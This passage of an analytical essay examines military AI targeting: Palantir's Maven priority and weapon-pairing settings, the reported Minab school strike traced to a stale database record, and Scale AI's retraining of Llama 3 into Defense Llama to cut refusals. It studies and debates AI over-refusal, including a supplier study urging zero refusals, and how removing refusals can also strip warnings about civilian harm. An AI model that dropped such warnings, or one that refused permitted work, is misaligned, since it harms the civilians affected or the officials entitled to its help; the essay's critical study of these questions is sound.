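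Palantir's *Target Priority* defines a priority as a whole number that indicates how urgently to engage a given type of target. The number belongs to a high-payoff target list and a target type, and it can also belong to a targeting area. For a target $x$, the published structure amounts to

$$\text{priority}(x) = P(\text{type}(x),\ \text{area}(x))$$

This is a table lookup and doesn't require a language model. Two missile launchers of the same type in the same area get the same number, even if one stands in an empty field and the other beside a clinic. A more detailed subtype can refine the order. Palantir's interface also uses the attack guidance matrix, a staff table listing when and how to attack each kind of target, and ties that guidance to the target type too. None of these published fields measures the expected harm to civilians at a particular site.

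In the terms of the worked example, the priority resembles the military value $V(x)$ with no costs subtracted. This follows from what the list is for. Army staffs use high-payoff lists to rank targets by how much their loss would help the unit's own plan, and deal with civilian harm through other steps, including legal review and the no-strike list. If Maven follows the published structure, civilian harm acts as a cap:

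$$\max_x\ \text{priority}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) \le \bar{h}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the expected civilian harm and $\bar{h}$ is the most that the rules allow without further approval. The cap keeps the worst cases off the list, but it treats a strike that would probably kill nobody the same as one just below the limit. A staff could partly correct for this by drawing a separate targeting area around each town and giving it lower priorities. Whether any staff does this is not public.

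Civilian harm might count again when the software matches a weapon to the target. Palantir calls this effector pairing, and Target Workbench can connect to several pairing programs, which other companies or the government may have written. Palantir gives no criteria for them in the brochure, and Stanley spoke only of the "best asset". An invented example shows how much could depend on that word. Suppose that an aircraft with a large bomb can reach the target in 5 minutes, with an expected civilian harm of 3, and a drone with a small warhead needs 20 minutes, with an expected harm of 0.5. The program picks the weapon with the lower cost:

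$$C = \lambda t + w h$$

where $t$ is the time in minutes, $\lambda$ the cost of a minute, $h$ the civilian harm and $w$ its weight. With a minute costing 0.1 and harm at full weight, the aircraft costs 3.5 and the drone 2.5, so the program chooses the drone. At a quarter weight it chooses the aircraft, by about 1.3 to 2.1. But an engineer could produce the same switch without touching the weight on civilian harm. Doubling the cost of a minute to 0.2 raises the aircraft's cost to 4 and the drone's to 4.5.

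Officials also emphasize time when they praise Maven in public, citing work cut from hours to minutes and the number of targets struck. Speed is a legitimate aim, since a mobile launcher may leave before the drone arrives. Public speeches are also poor evidence of what a pairing program computes. Still, a team judged on minutes saved would have a reason to set $\lambda$ high, as would a supplier that wants its contract renewed.

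Palantir also writes that the system captures users' decisions so that they can keep evaluating how weapons are used. These records could help the state find bad pairings. But busy staff approve most of what they see, so the records could also entrench bad pairings if a team treats every approval as proof that the pairing was right.

### Who configures Maven

Official descriptions of who owns Maven differ. In the message announcing the wider access, the Marine Corps described it as a government-owned, contractor-operated platform whose data and interfaces belong to the Defense Department, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, which relays a DefenseScoop report. Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". Both descriptions could be accurate, for example if the government owns the data and its installation while Palantir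 owns and updates the underlying product. The full contract terms, which would settle this, are not public.

Military users do some of the configuring. Marine commands must name a lead for implementing Maven, and the Marines have replaced their manual situation reports with an application inside it. Stanley told the September conference that the "operational community" takes the process his side develops and reconstructs it. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, attributes Maven's success to its having "very little structure". In Target Workbench, users with the right permissions can rearrange columns, choose the available actions and issue warnings.

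*TM 30 ADVANCED BUILDER*, an unofficial draft manual on a public website, presents itself as the work of the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team, an Army data team in Europe. Its contents list includes lessons on creating object types from a command's requirements and on rules for when information appears on the screen. The manual's origin is unverified, so it is not evidence that soldiers do these things. If it is genuine, soldiers far from Palantir's engineers control some of the settings that can hide a downside.

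The responsibilities probably divide roughly as follows. The second column is partly inference from product documentation and officials' remarks.

| Setting | Who probably chooses it | What it can do to a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Object types and links | Palantir supplies a standard set, which customers can extend | Reveal or hide it |
| Data feeds, including the no-strike list | The agencies that own the data, and whoever connects it | Reveal or hide it |
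| Target priorities | Military staff | Outweigh it with military value |
| Columns, warnings and approvals | Authorised users | Reveal, hide or cap it |
| Pairing criteria | Not public | Weight it |
| Language model and prompts | Not public | Reveal, hide or weight it |

On this evidence, the state's own staff probably write the priorities, which are the most explicit numbers in the published design. Palantir should therefore not be treated as the author of every preference in Maven. Its clearest influence is on the format of those numbers. A staff officer who enters one whole number per target type has made a military judgement, but the format gave the officer no way to specify how that number should fall when there is a clinic next door. Responsibility for the format is also shared, because Palantir appears to have copied it from Army doctrine.

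The public knows least about the settings that could weight civilian harm directly, though the Pentagon's program office may know them well. Feinberg's promise of testing would be valuable if it covered the pairing criteria, but an authorising official usually decides whether a system is secure enough to run on a network, not whether it ranks options as the state would want. When DefenseScoop asked Palantir about the use of Maven, the company referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security.

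Poland's purchase raises the problem for a state that did not commission the system. The five-year contract is worth about $300 million, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026), citing Politico. After protests in Warsaw over data security, Defence Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz said that all access keys, servers and information would remain exclusively with the Polish armed forces. That would keep the data under Polish control and could make it easier for Poland to test the system itself, but it does not settle whether Poland can read and change the criteria that came with the software. The ministry is also developing two national systems that might eventually replace foreign tools, so it evidently does not consider custody of the servers sufficient.

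### Approving a target and composing the list

Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The product documentation supports part of this. Target Workbench has approval stages, restricts what each user can see and do, and keeps a list of the changes made to each target. The former official who was unimpressed by Stanley's video also told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war with Iran, contrary to what many viewers concluded from the video.

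Approving a target is a narrower power than composing the list, but Palantir's statement covers both in one sentence. Palantir advertises in the brochure that Target Workbench helps users see where to search for targets and which ones have priority. A person may still make the final selection, but from a set that the software has already searched, filtered and sorted. Political scientists call control over the set of options "agenda power", and it can be considerable even when someone else holds a veto.

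Let $X$ be all the options that the force could carry out, $L$ those on the screen, and $U$ their value to the state, with doing nothing worth 0. Even an approver who judges everything on the screen perfectly can lose

$$\max_{x \in X \cup \{0\}} U(x)\ -\ \max_{x \in L \cup \{0\}} U(x)$$

The veto guarantees a result no worse than doing nothing. In the worked example, the state lost 2 points after the threat because the tool offered only strikes and left out jamming. The state would still have lost those points if a careful officer had rejected both strikes.

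The published pace of strikes in the war with Iran is not enough to tell whether officers reviewed each target carefully or approved it without looking. Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. But many people can review targets at once. If each review took one person half an hour, 2,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, and a large headquarters could do that with about 25 people working ten hours a day for four days.

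Checking whether the list is missing targets is much harder than checking the targets on it. The reviewer of a single card can compare the image with the description, look at the age of the intelligence and ask about the building next door. To find missing targets, the reviewer would have to go through detections that never became cards and options that the software never proposed. The change log in Target Workbench is little help because it tracks changes to existing targets. Records elsewhere in the platform might contain the missing candidates, if someone has decided to keep them.

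How much this matters depends on how the Pentagon uses Maven next. The former official worries that the new status could push Maven from showing commanders the situation towards also issuing orders through the same screen, with "targeting off of it". When a system only shows the situation, people reviewing a target can bring in information from elsewhere before they act. If the same platform finds and ranks the target, selects the weapon and transmits the order, an omission in its data can go uncorrected through every step. The official also thinks that making Maven the main command platform would lock the Pentagon in "for a decade", which would weaken the threat of cancellation that normally keeps a contractor's preferences in line with the customer's.

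The Pentagon could test for such omissions without exposing anything to outsiders. It could rerun the ranking and pairing on a past week's detections with one setting changed, and count how many recommendations differ. It could also ask experienced officers to plan from the raw intelligence without Maven and compare their options with Maven's. Nobody appears to have published either kind of test on Maven, so there is no public evidence on whether any of Palantir's settings has changed a recommendation.

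## The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land that had once been part of the base. US Central Command (Centcom) carried out the attack and had used Maven to prepare its targets. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of the evidence about the causes comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's internal investigation to Bloomberg and CNN.

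Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 182. In the first week, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, which Reuters could not confirm, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Iranian authorities then put the total at 175 or more, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In November, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported 168 dead in all, including 123 children aged 7 to 12, according to the Russian state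 outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). The 168 in the earlier Iranian count may therefore have included adults as well as children.

In March, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed the numbers, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports. By then, Human Rights Watch had matched some of the names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets.

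### An investigation without a published report

The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. Two days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom. Investigators submitted their findings in April, and Centcom was still reviewing them in late June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which includes Bloomberg's reporting. By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report at least until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

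The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by late November. The House defense bill would require it to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon would still decide when the report was complete.

CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which is responsible for the official target database, had been asked to join an initial, more superficial review, according to CNN's report in Egypt Independent. A deeper review would probably be the best way to find out whether other records contain the same kind of error.

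A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It found that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission is an investigative body, not a court, and the US government rejects its assessment, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*. Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

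### How a school kept its military record

The UN mission also concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. The missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, so the error was in what the planners believed the building was.

Satellite images show the school and the base as one compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a public website.

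An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, people familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg. The tool was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets. According to the Los Angeles Times, analysts reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

The database, called the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said in 2020 that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon plans to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule and both systems are now in use. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 after the strike, still treats MIDB as the authoritative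 source.

MIDB holds both the national no-strike lists and the target lists, so an officer who checked the Minab site against the no-strike list would have been comparing two entries in the same database. If nobody had recorded the school as a school, it would probably have been missing from the no-strike list too.

Old imagery is part of the explanation, but it does not fully fit the dates. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery, which would date from about 2019, when the fence and the playground were already there. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* says the imagery did not show the school, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image. Some of the material may have been older. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, much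 of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Someone may also have looked at a picture of the school and trusted the label in the database.

US doctrine offers a further check called target vetting, in which officials assess the intelligence behind a target, including new imagery and any disagreement about what the target is. The 2019 note was evidence of such a disagreement, but reviewers would have had to search the unconnected tool to find it. Vetting is optional, though a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Centcom vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started this formal process.

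### Warnings that commanders overrode

CNN also reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts that some Iranian records were out of date and needed rechecking. Adding a flagged site to the strike list required a senior officer's approval, according to a Bulgarian account of CNN's report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders went ahead despite the alerts. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the school strike.

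Analysts had been updating the records, but they started with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites until last. That order made sense if the main worry was missing a launcher that had moved, but it left the school, which was easy to identify from public sources, among the least-checked sites on the list.

A commander also learns little about any particular building from a warning about age alone. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 targets carry the warning, and that three of the 600 are schools or clinics wrongly listed as military. If the other 400 are all correct, the chance that a target is wrong is 0.5% among those with the warning, compared with 0.3% across the whole list. A busy commander could easily start ignoring the warning, even though striking the three wrong targets could kill hundreds of people. The analyst's note was much more useful because it was about this specific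 building.

Centcom did not have, or was not given, the time to update everything. Starting in 2017, the Pentagon tried to update several thousand outdated North Korean targets, and the critical information alone took more than a year. Before the attack on Iran, staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 targets within days.

### Competing explanations

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said the compound was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance, and had probably been on a list that the US had compiled over decades. They said analysts missed the changes or failed to add public information about the school to the database. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike,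 but without comparing old and new images, they had little reason to doubt the record.

The evidence about MIDB supports this explanation. Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would be unlikely to make the same mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. But a model that could search only the official record would have found an IRGC facility there, as the human planners did. His article also appeared in March, six months before officials told Bloomberg that reliance on Maven had contributed.

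Other accounts emphasize speed. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can validate its steps. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut hours of work on target lists to several minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says Maven reportedly adopted the wrong classification and passed it on without verification. But the Trump administration set the deadline, for a war it chose to start. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets planned in advance "just isn't the same thing" as reacting quickly during combat.

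Despite the speed of the process, about three dozen people handled the Minab target before the first missile launched, according to Berliner Zeitung. Lawyers checked whether the target was lawful, and specialists estimated civilian harm. The commander confirmed, as required, that there was enough intelligence and that precautions for civilians were adequate.

Three dozen reviewers sounds like a strong safeguard, but only if they check the building independently. Let $q$ be the chance that one reviewer working independently notices the error, $n$ the number of reviewers, and $r$ the chance that everyone simply relies on the same database record. The chance that they all miss the error is

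$$P(\text{missed}) = r + (1-r)(1-q)^n$$

If 36 reviewers each have a 10% chance of noticing the error and never rely on a shared record, they all miss it only about 2% of the time. If there is an even chance that they all trust the record, they all miss it 51% of the time, and adding another hundred reviewers barely helps. The Pentagon's investigators reportedly found that people along the whole chain were very confident in the false assumption that the site was still an IRGC facility.

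AI's role is the least certain. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets", according to the Los Angeles Times. That wording does not specify whether software moved the school up the list, a planner selected it, or both. The IRGC's naval division was already high on Centcom's list, so the site might well have become a target without Maven. Officials also told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they misunderstood what the software does, which would have been dangerous even if every algorithm in Maven had worked as designed.

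Even less evidence connects Claude to the strike. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that Maven, the larger system around Claude, mattered more to US targeting, and that commentators were wrong to treat Claude as the main driver. Albergotti describes Claude's role as scanning and summarising documents. None of these accounts shows that Claude processed the Minab record. If it did, an accurate summary would have repeated the record's error. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March whether AI had helped to identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing the investigation.

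### What an integrator could have added

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence suggests its software failed. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that personnel often develop an understanding of such tools that differs from the contract.

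Bloomberg could not establish why Centcom staff expected Maven to catch old data. One possible reason is that Palantir's Target Workbench brochure advertises warnings about ageing intelligence. It is not publicly known whether Centcom's version had these warnings or whether anyone had switched them on.

After the strike, Palantir built new functions into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. An integrator can evidently supply this kind of check, although nobody has shown that it would have flagged the Minab target. Several other additions would have been possible in principle. The second and third columns of the table are inferences from how the systems divide responsibility.

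| Addition | What it would have needed | Who would have had to order or allow it |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the tool holding the 2019 note | Access to the tool, and a way to match notes to targets by location | The agencies that own the tool and the database |
| The date of the last check beside each target | A reliable date in the official record | Centcom or the Maven program office |
| Automatic comparison of old and new images | Recent images of fixed sites | Centcom and its imagery suppliers |
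| A search of public maps and business listings | A copy of public data on the classified network | The officials who authorise the network |
| A block on approval until someone resolves a warning | A rule on who may override it | Military commanders |

Palantir could have proposed any of these without being asked, and it knows its product better than its customer does. But its contracts reportedly leave responsibility for catching bad intelligence with the government, and if Palantir offered to do this, it would take on some of the blame for any errors it missed. It therefore has a reason to wait until the customer asks. The customer may not ask if its staff believe the software already catches these errors.

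A block on approval would have been the strongest addition, but CNN's account shows how it could fail. The Pentagon's platform already required a senior officer to approve flagged targets, and they approved them. Software could have made officers enter a reason for each override, which would at least have shown investigators whether anyone had thought about the school.

The state therefore chose the building's classification, the setting that did the most obvious damage, and left the analyst's tool unconnected. It is not known who, if anyone, decided how much checking Maven would do. The analyst had told one other person about the problem, and commanders reportedly saw general warnings about the age of the data. The planners working in Maven may have seen neither the analyst's concern nor those warnings. Palantir employs former senior officers inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software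 running, but there is no public evidence that they knew about the bad record.

The missing note probably changed the recommendation. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. There is no comparable evidence about any of Palantir's choices. The Pentagon could get some by rerunning the February target list through Maven twice, once with the 2019 note attached to the Minab record and once without the note but with Palantir's new checks switched on. If the checks flagged the school in the second run, their absence in February would have mattered.

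Giving civilian harm a higher weight would not have been enough, because the record left out the children inside the school, so the harm to them would still have counted as zero.

### Fewer people, faster assessments

The Pentagon had been cutting the staff most likely to notice when civilians had been overlooked. It launched a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). The programme's teams helped draw up no-strike lists that included schools, told commanders where civilians were concentrated, and suggested smaller weapons (Michigan Public, 2026). Hegseth cut their staff by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

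No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve the team in planning, officials told Bloomberg. The review had become routine but was not mandatory. Bloomberg's sources could not tell whether it would have exposed the error, and a team that started from MIDB might have accepted the same label as everyone else. But mapping the civilians around a target is a different task from confirming that the target is military, so a review might have found the school.

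The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon's central office for this work, shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* cites these figures from the center's annual report. The Pentagon also stopped developing a data platform that would have kept standard records of civilian harm.

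Meanwhile, the center was building two AI tools. One uses Maven to give commands a fuller picture of the civilian environment. A defense official told The Intercept that it provided a "better layer of protection". The other is a prototype assistant that runs on Ask Sage, with the center's civilian-harm data added. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97%.

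At that rate, a ten-hour assessment would take 18 minutes. If the saving held outside the exercise, nine people could produce about seven and a half times as many assessments as 40 people could before. The staff cuts would then look harmless, but only if the fast assessments were as good as the slow ones. The figure measures only time, not how many schools or clinics the assistant missed, how current its data was, or whether any commander changed a plan after reading its answer. An assistant that relied on the MIDB entry for Minab could have produced a wrong assessment in 18 minutes.

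To measure the assistant's accuracy, the center would need to test it on places where the center already knew what was there and whom a strike had harmed. The abandoned data platform could have supplied some of those cases. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, told Congress that the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. He knew of one active civilian casualty investigation, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions.

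## Scale AI's Defense Llama and the removal of refusals

The data used in the Minab strike did not show the harm the strike would cause. Such harm can also go unmentioned when an integrator retrains a model and changes which concerns appear in its answers. Scale AI retrained a model for military users in 2024, and one of its managers plainly explained why.

### From Llama 3 to Defense Llama

Scale AI announced Defense Llama on November 4, 2024, the day Meta lifted its ban on military uses of Llama for US agencies. Llama 3 is an open model, so Scale could retrain it without Meta's help, although Scale describes the result as a collaboration.

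Scale AI first used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model on questions paired with good answers. Its *Defense Llama* (2024) lists the material as military doctrine, international humanitarian law, and policies that match the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. Scale then used reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people judge or rewrite a model's answers and further training moves it towards the ones they prefer. Dan Tadross, then Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, said in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* that this step was meant to fix the model's tone, since officers do not trust an answer that reads like a social media post. The intelligence agencies already had style guides, so his team built its examples from those.

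The other problem was that the models refused some requests. Scale had been testing language models with combatant commands and the Marine Corps University's School of Advanced Warfighting. Tadross said it made sense for a public chatbot to avoid questions about warfare, drug use or human trafficking. But the models kept refusing after Scale had set them up on secure networks for trained and approved officials. Even in an exercise, he said, an officer told "You should seek a diplomatic solution" will get very upset and "slam the laptop closed." Scale therefore looked for a way to minimise refusals.

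Other suppliers share this complaint. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a study by the military-model maker EdgeRunner AI, reports that many models decline realistic military questions, at widely varying rates. It argues for a goal of zero refusals.

Scale does not appear to have published its training examples, so outsiders know that the company wanted fewer refusals but not what kind of answer it taught the model to give instead.

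### Declining a task and mentioning an alternative

The reply that Tadross quoted declines the task and also names an alternative to force. A model can do either without the other, as these possible replies to the planner with the supply road show:

| | Raises no cost or alternative | Raises a cost or an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task | Ranks the two strikes | Ranks the two strikes, and adds that the adversary has threatened to retaliate and that jamming is possible |
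| Declines the task | Apologises and calls the request out of scope | Recommends diplomacy instead |

The officer Tadross describes wants a reply from the top row. The officer would keep the laptop open after either reply in that row, but the planner would learn about the retaliation only from the one on the right.

Whether diplomacy is a useful suggestion depends on the user. A division headquarters cannot negotiate with the enemy government, and by the time it is choosing between strikes, political leaders have presumably decided to fight. There is also no war to avoid in an exercise. The suggestion makes more sense at a combatant command, because US joint doctrine expects staffs at that level to consider diplomatic and economic measures alongside military ones. Tadross said some users at combatant commands already had access to Defense Llama.

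It also matters whether the reply depends on the plan. Let $C$ be the event that a plan has a serious cost that the planner has overlooked, and $A$ the event that the model recommends diplomacy. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(\neg C \mid A)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid \neg C)}$$

Suppose that one plan in five has an overlooked cost. If the model recommends diplomacy for half of all plans, whether or not they have such a cost, its reply leaves the chance of one at 20%, and the officer is right to ignore it. If it recommends diplomacy for 60% of the plans with an overlooked cost and 10% of the others, its reply raises the chance to 60%, and ignoring it is a mistake. Tadross blamed training that steers models away from whole topics, which suggests that the reply had little to do with the particular plan. That is plausible, but one reply isn't enough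 to tell. Someone would have to give the model many plans, with and without overlooked costs, and count how often it recommends diplomacy for each kind.

A refusal could easily be partly habit and partly a sign of an overlooked cost. Suppose that 20% of plans have an overlooked cost, and that the original model declines 84% of those plans and 50% of the others. In the measures that Gupta and Tanwisuth used, its ability to tell the two groups apart, $d'$, is 1. If retraining made the model much less reluctant, raising $c$ by 2, but left $d'$ unchanged, it would decline only 16% of the plans with an overlooked cost and 2% of the others. Each remaining refusal would deserve more attention, because a refused plan would have about a 64% chance of an overlooked cost, compared with 30% for the original model. But 84% of the plans with such a cost would now pass without a refusal, up from 16%. The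 officer would get a much better tool, but the state would lose most of its warnings unless the model started to raise the costs in its answers.

Training against refusals could make a model less likely to offer unrequested advice. When a person rewrites "You should seek a diplomatic solution" as a ranked list of strikes, the new example supplies the missing list but includes no alternative to a strike. A model trained on many such examples could learn to complete the task without suggesting alternatives. To avoid this, the trainers would have to include examples that complete the task and then raise an awkward point, which Scale may have done. The model follows the style of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Under that office's standards, analysts are also supposed to consider alternative explanations, but Scale mentions only the office's style and tone.

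The humanitarian law in the training data is a reason for some optimism. It requires commanders to take precautions for civilians, so a model that has learned it might flag the clinic next door, which a public chatbot's refusal would not do. But humanitarian law governs how forces fight, while separate law governs whether they may go to war. Doctrine is also mostly about carrying out a mission. After Scale's training, the model therefore seems more likely to still raise the risk to civilians near a target than the risk of retaliation or the question of whether to attack.

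### The demonstration and the advertisement

Tadross demonstrated Defense Llama to DefenseScoop alongside another commercial model, which the article does not name. He asked which munition a planner should choose to destroy a hardened structure while minimising collateral damage to a nearby civilian facility. Defense Llama gave a long answer that listed factors to consider, including the distance to civilian facilities and the time available. The other model replied with an apology, a statement that the question was out of its scope and a recommendation to seek other options. It also refused to describe the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, which any officer responsible for protecting a base might ask about. Defense Llama answered that question in several paragraphs.

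Refusing the munitions question did not help the civilians. The planner wanted to spare them, and the model gave neither help nor information about the facility. If refusals are mostly like this one, Scale was right to remove them. But Scale chose the questions, so this refusal may not be typical. The other model also may not have been Llama 3, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the retraining. And because the question mentioned the civilian facility, Defense Llama did not have to raise it unprompted. A harder test would mention the facility only in an attached document.

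Scale used a similar question in its advertising, with worse results. A picture on its website showed a user asking which JDAMs (kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones) an F-35B could use against a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. The sample answer listed three bombs weighing between 500 and 2,000 pounds. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, told The Intercept that such advice would be "worthless" without more information about the building, and he also found technical errors in the answer. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said the answer "completely fails" to match a weapon to the target while minimising civilian deaths, and that the choice of munition is only one factor in limiting the damage.

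The experts objected to the question as much as to the answer. Ball said that by specifying a JDAM, the user had excluded the weapons that forces generally use when they want less collateral damage. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, said that the answer would be more dangerous for a non-specialist because it reinforced the probably false assumption that the weapon had to be a JDAM. This resembles the worked example in which the tool offered only strikes, except that here the user narrowed the options and the model answered within those limits. A human specialist would have asked why it had to be a JDAM, and that question might have protected civilians better than a refusal or a recommendation of diplomacy.

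Scale's spokesperson, Heather Horniak, replied that the picture was only meant to show that a customised model "can respond to military-focused questions". She called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example on a website as the output of a deployed model. The company then added the caption "for demo purposes only". The reply is fair, since Defense Llama shouldn't be judged by an answer it may never have produced. But the picture does show that Scale thought a model that answers the question as asked would attract customers. Scale did not respond when The Intercept asked whether military customers used the tool this way.

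### Defense Llama and Donovan since 2024

Scale still offered the model in 2026, but less prominently. The product page, Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, describes a group of custom models built on Llama 3 and no longer uses the name Defense Llama in its title. Scale AI's *Donovan*, the page for the platform government users use to access the model, lists Defense Llama among other ready-made options. No independent account of the model's current users appears to be public.

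Use of Donovan has spread. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a five-year agreement with Scale worth up to $100 million, starting with a $40.7 million project to prepare data, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025). The Pentagon raised the ceiling to $500 million in May 2026. Harris (2026), writing for the company in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, says that any part of the department can now start its own project without a new competition, and that Donovan runs on the unclassified, secret and top-secret networks. The announcement does not mention Defense Llama. Gokmen (2026) reports in *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* that Tadross now leads Scale's public sector business and that Meta acquired 49% of the company in 2025. Scale also supplies agents for Thunderforge, a military planning project shared with Anduril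 and Microsoft.

The retrained model may matter less than it did. In *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a Scale article from November 2026, Mohamed describes the model as the smallest part of a government system, because customers swap models every few months. Replacing a fine-tuned model also removes whatever Scale trained into it, but the wrapper can stay in place.

Customers can see and change much of that wrapper in Donovan. Donovan's page shows a no-code screen for building agents, with an editable system prompt, a choice of models and a list of data sources. The sample prompt tells the model to act as a military intelligence analyst, analyse documents accurately and always cite sources. A military unit could add an instruction to complete the task and then name any serious cost or option that the question leaves out. This would take almost no effort and might restore some of what the training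 removed. It would not be fully reliable, because models followed instructions about costs unevenly in the experiments by Yamin, Kelly and colleagues. Staff would also soon stop reading the model's concerns if it raised one with every answer.

The platform also lets customers compare models side by side. The sample screen shows scores for factual accuracy, invented content, speed, and recall of the material the model was given. The recall score might show that a model had ignored a report about the village, but none of the four would show that a model had failed to suggest jamming when no document mentioned it.

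Scale also helps decide what counts as a good military model. In 2024 the Pentagon's AI office chose the company to develop ways of testing language models, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that Scale was helping to build the benchmarks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that companies are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technologies in which they have a financial stake. Scale tests its own defense models for domain knowledge and government terminology, which is much narrower than the lawful conduct that some outside benchmarks measure. If a test penalizes a model for refusing but not for leaving out a warning, training that removes both refusals and warnings will look like an improvement with no drawbacks. Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* calls the company "AI's judgment layer" and says that its testing ensures safe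 and lawful decisions, a claim that a test of vocabulary would not support.

### The Pentagon's request for fewer refusals

A Pentagon document about OpenAI weakens the explanation that a contractor removed a safeguard to please its users. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how The Intercept obtained the document through a freedom of information lawsuit, along with more than 400 pages about the department's AI contracts. In those contracts, which date from July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for up to $200 million.

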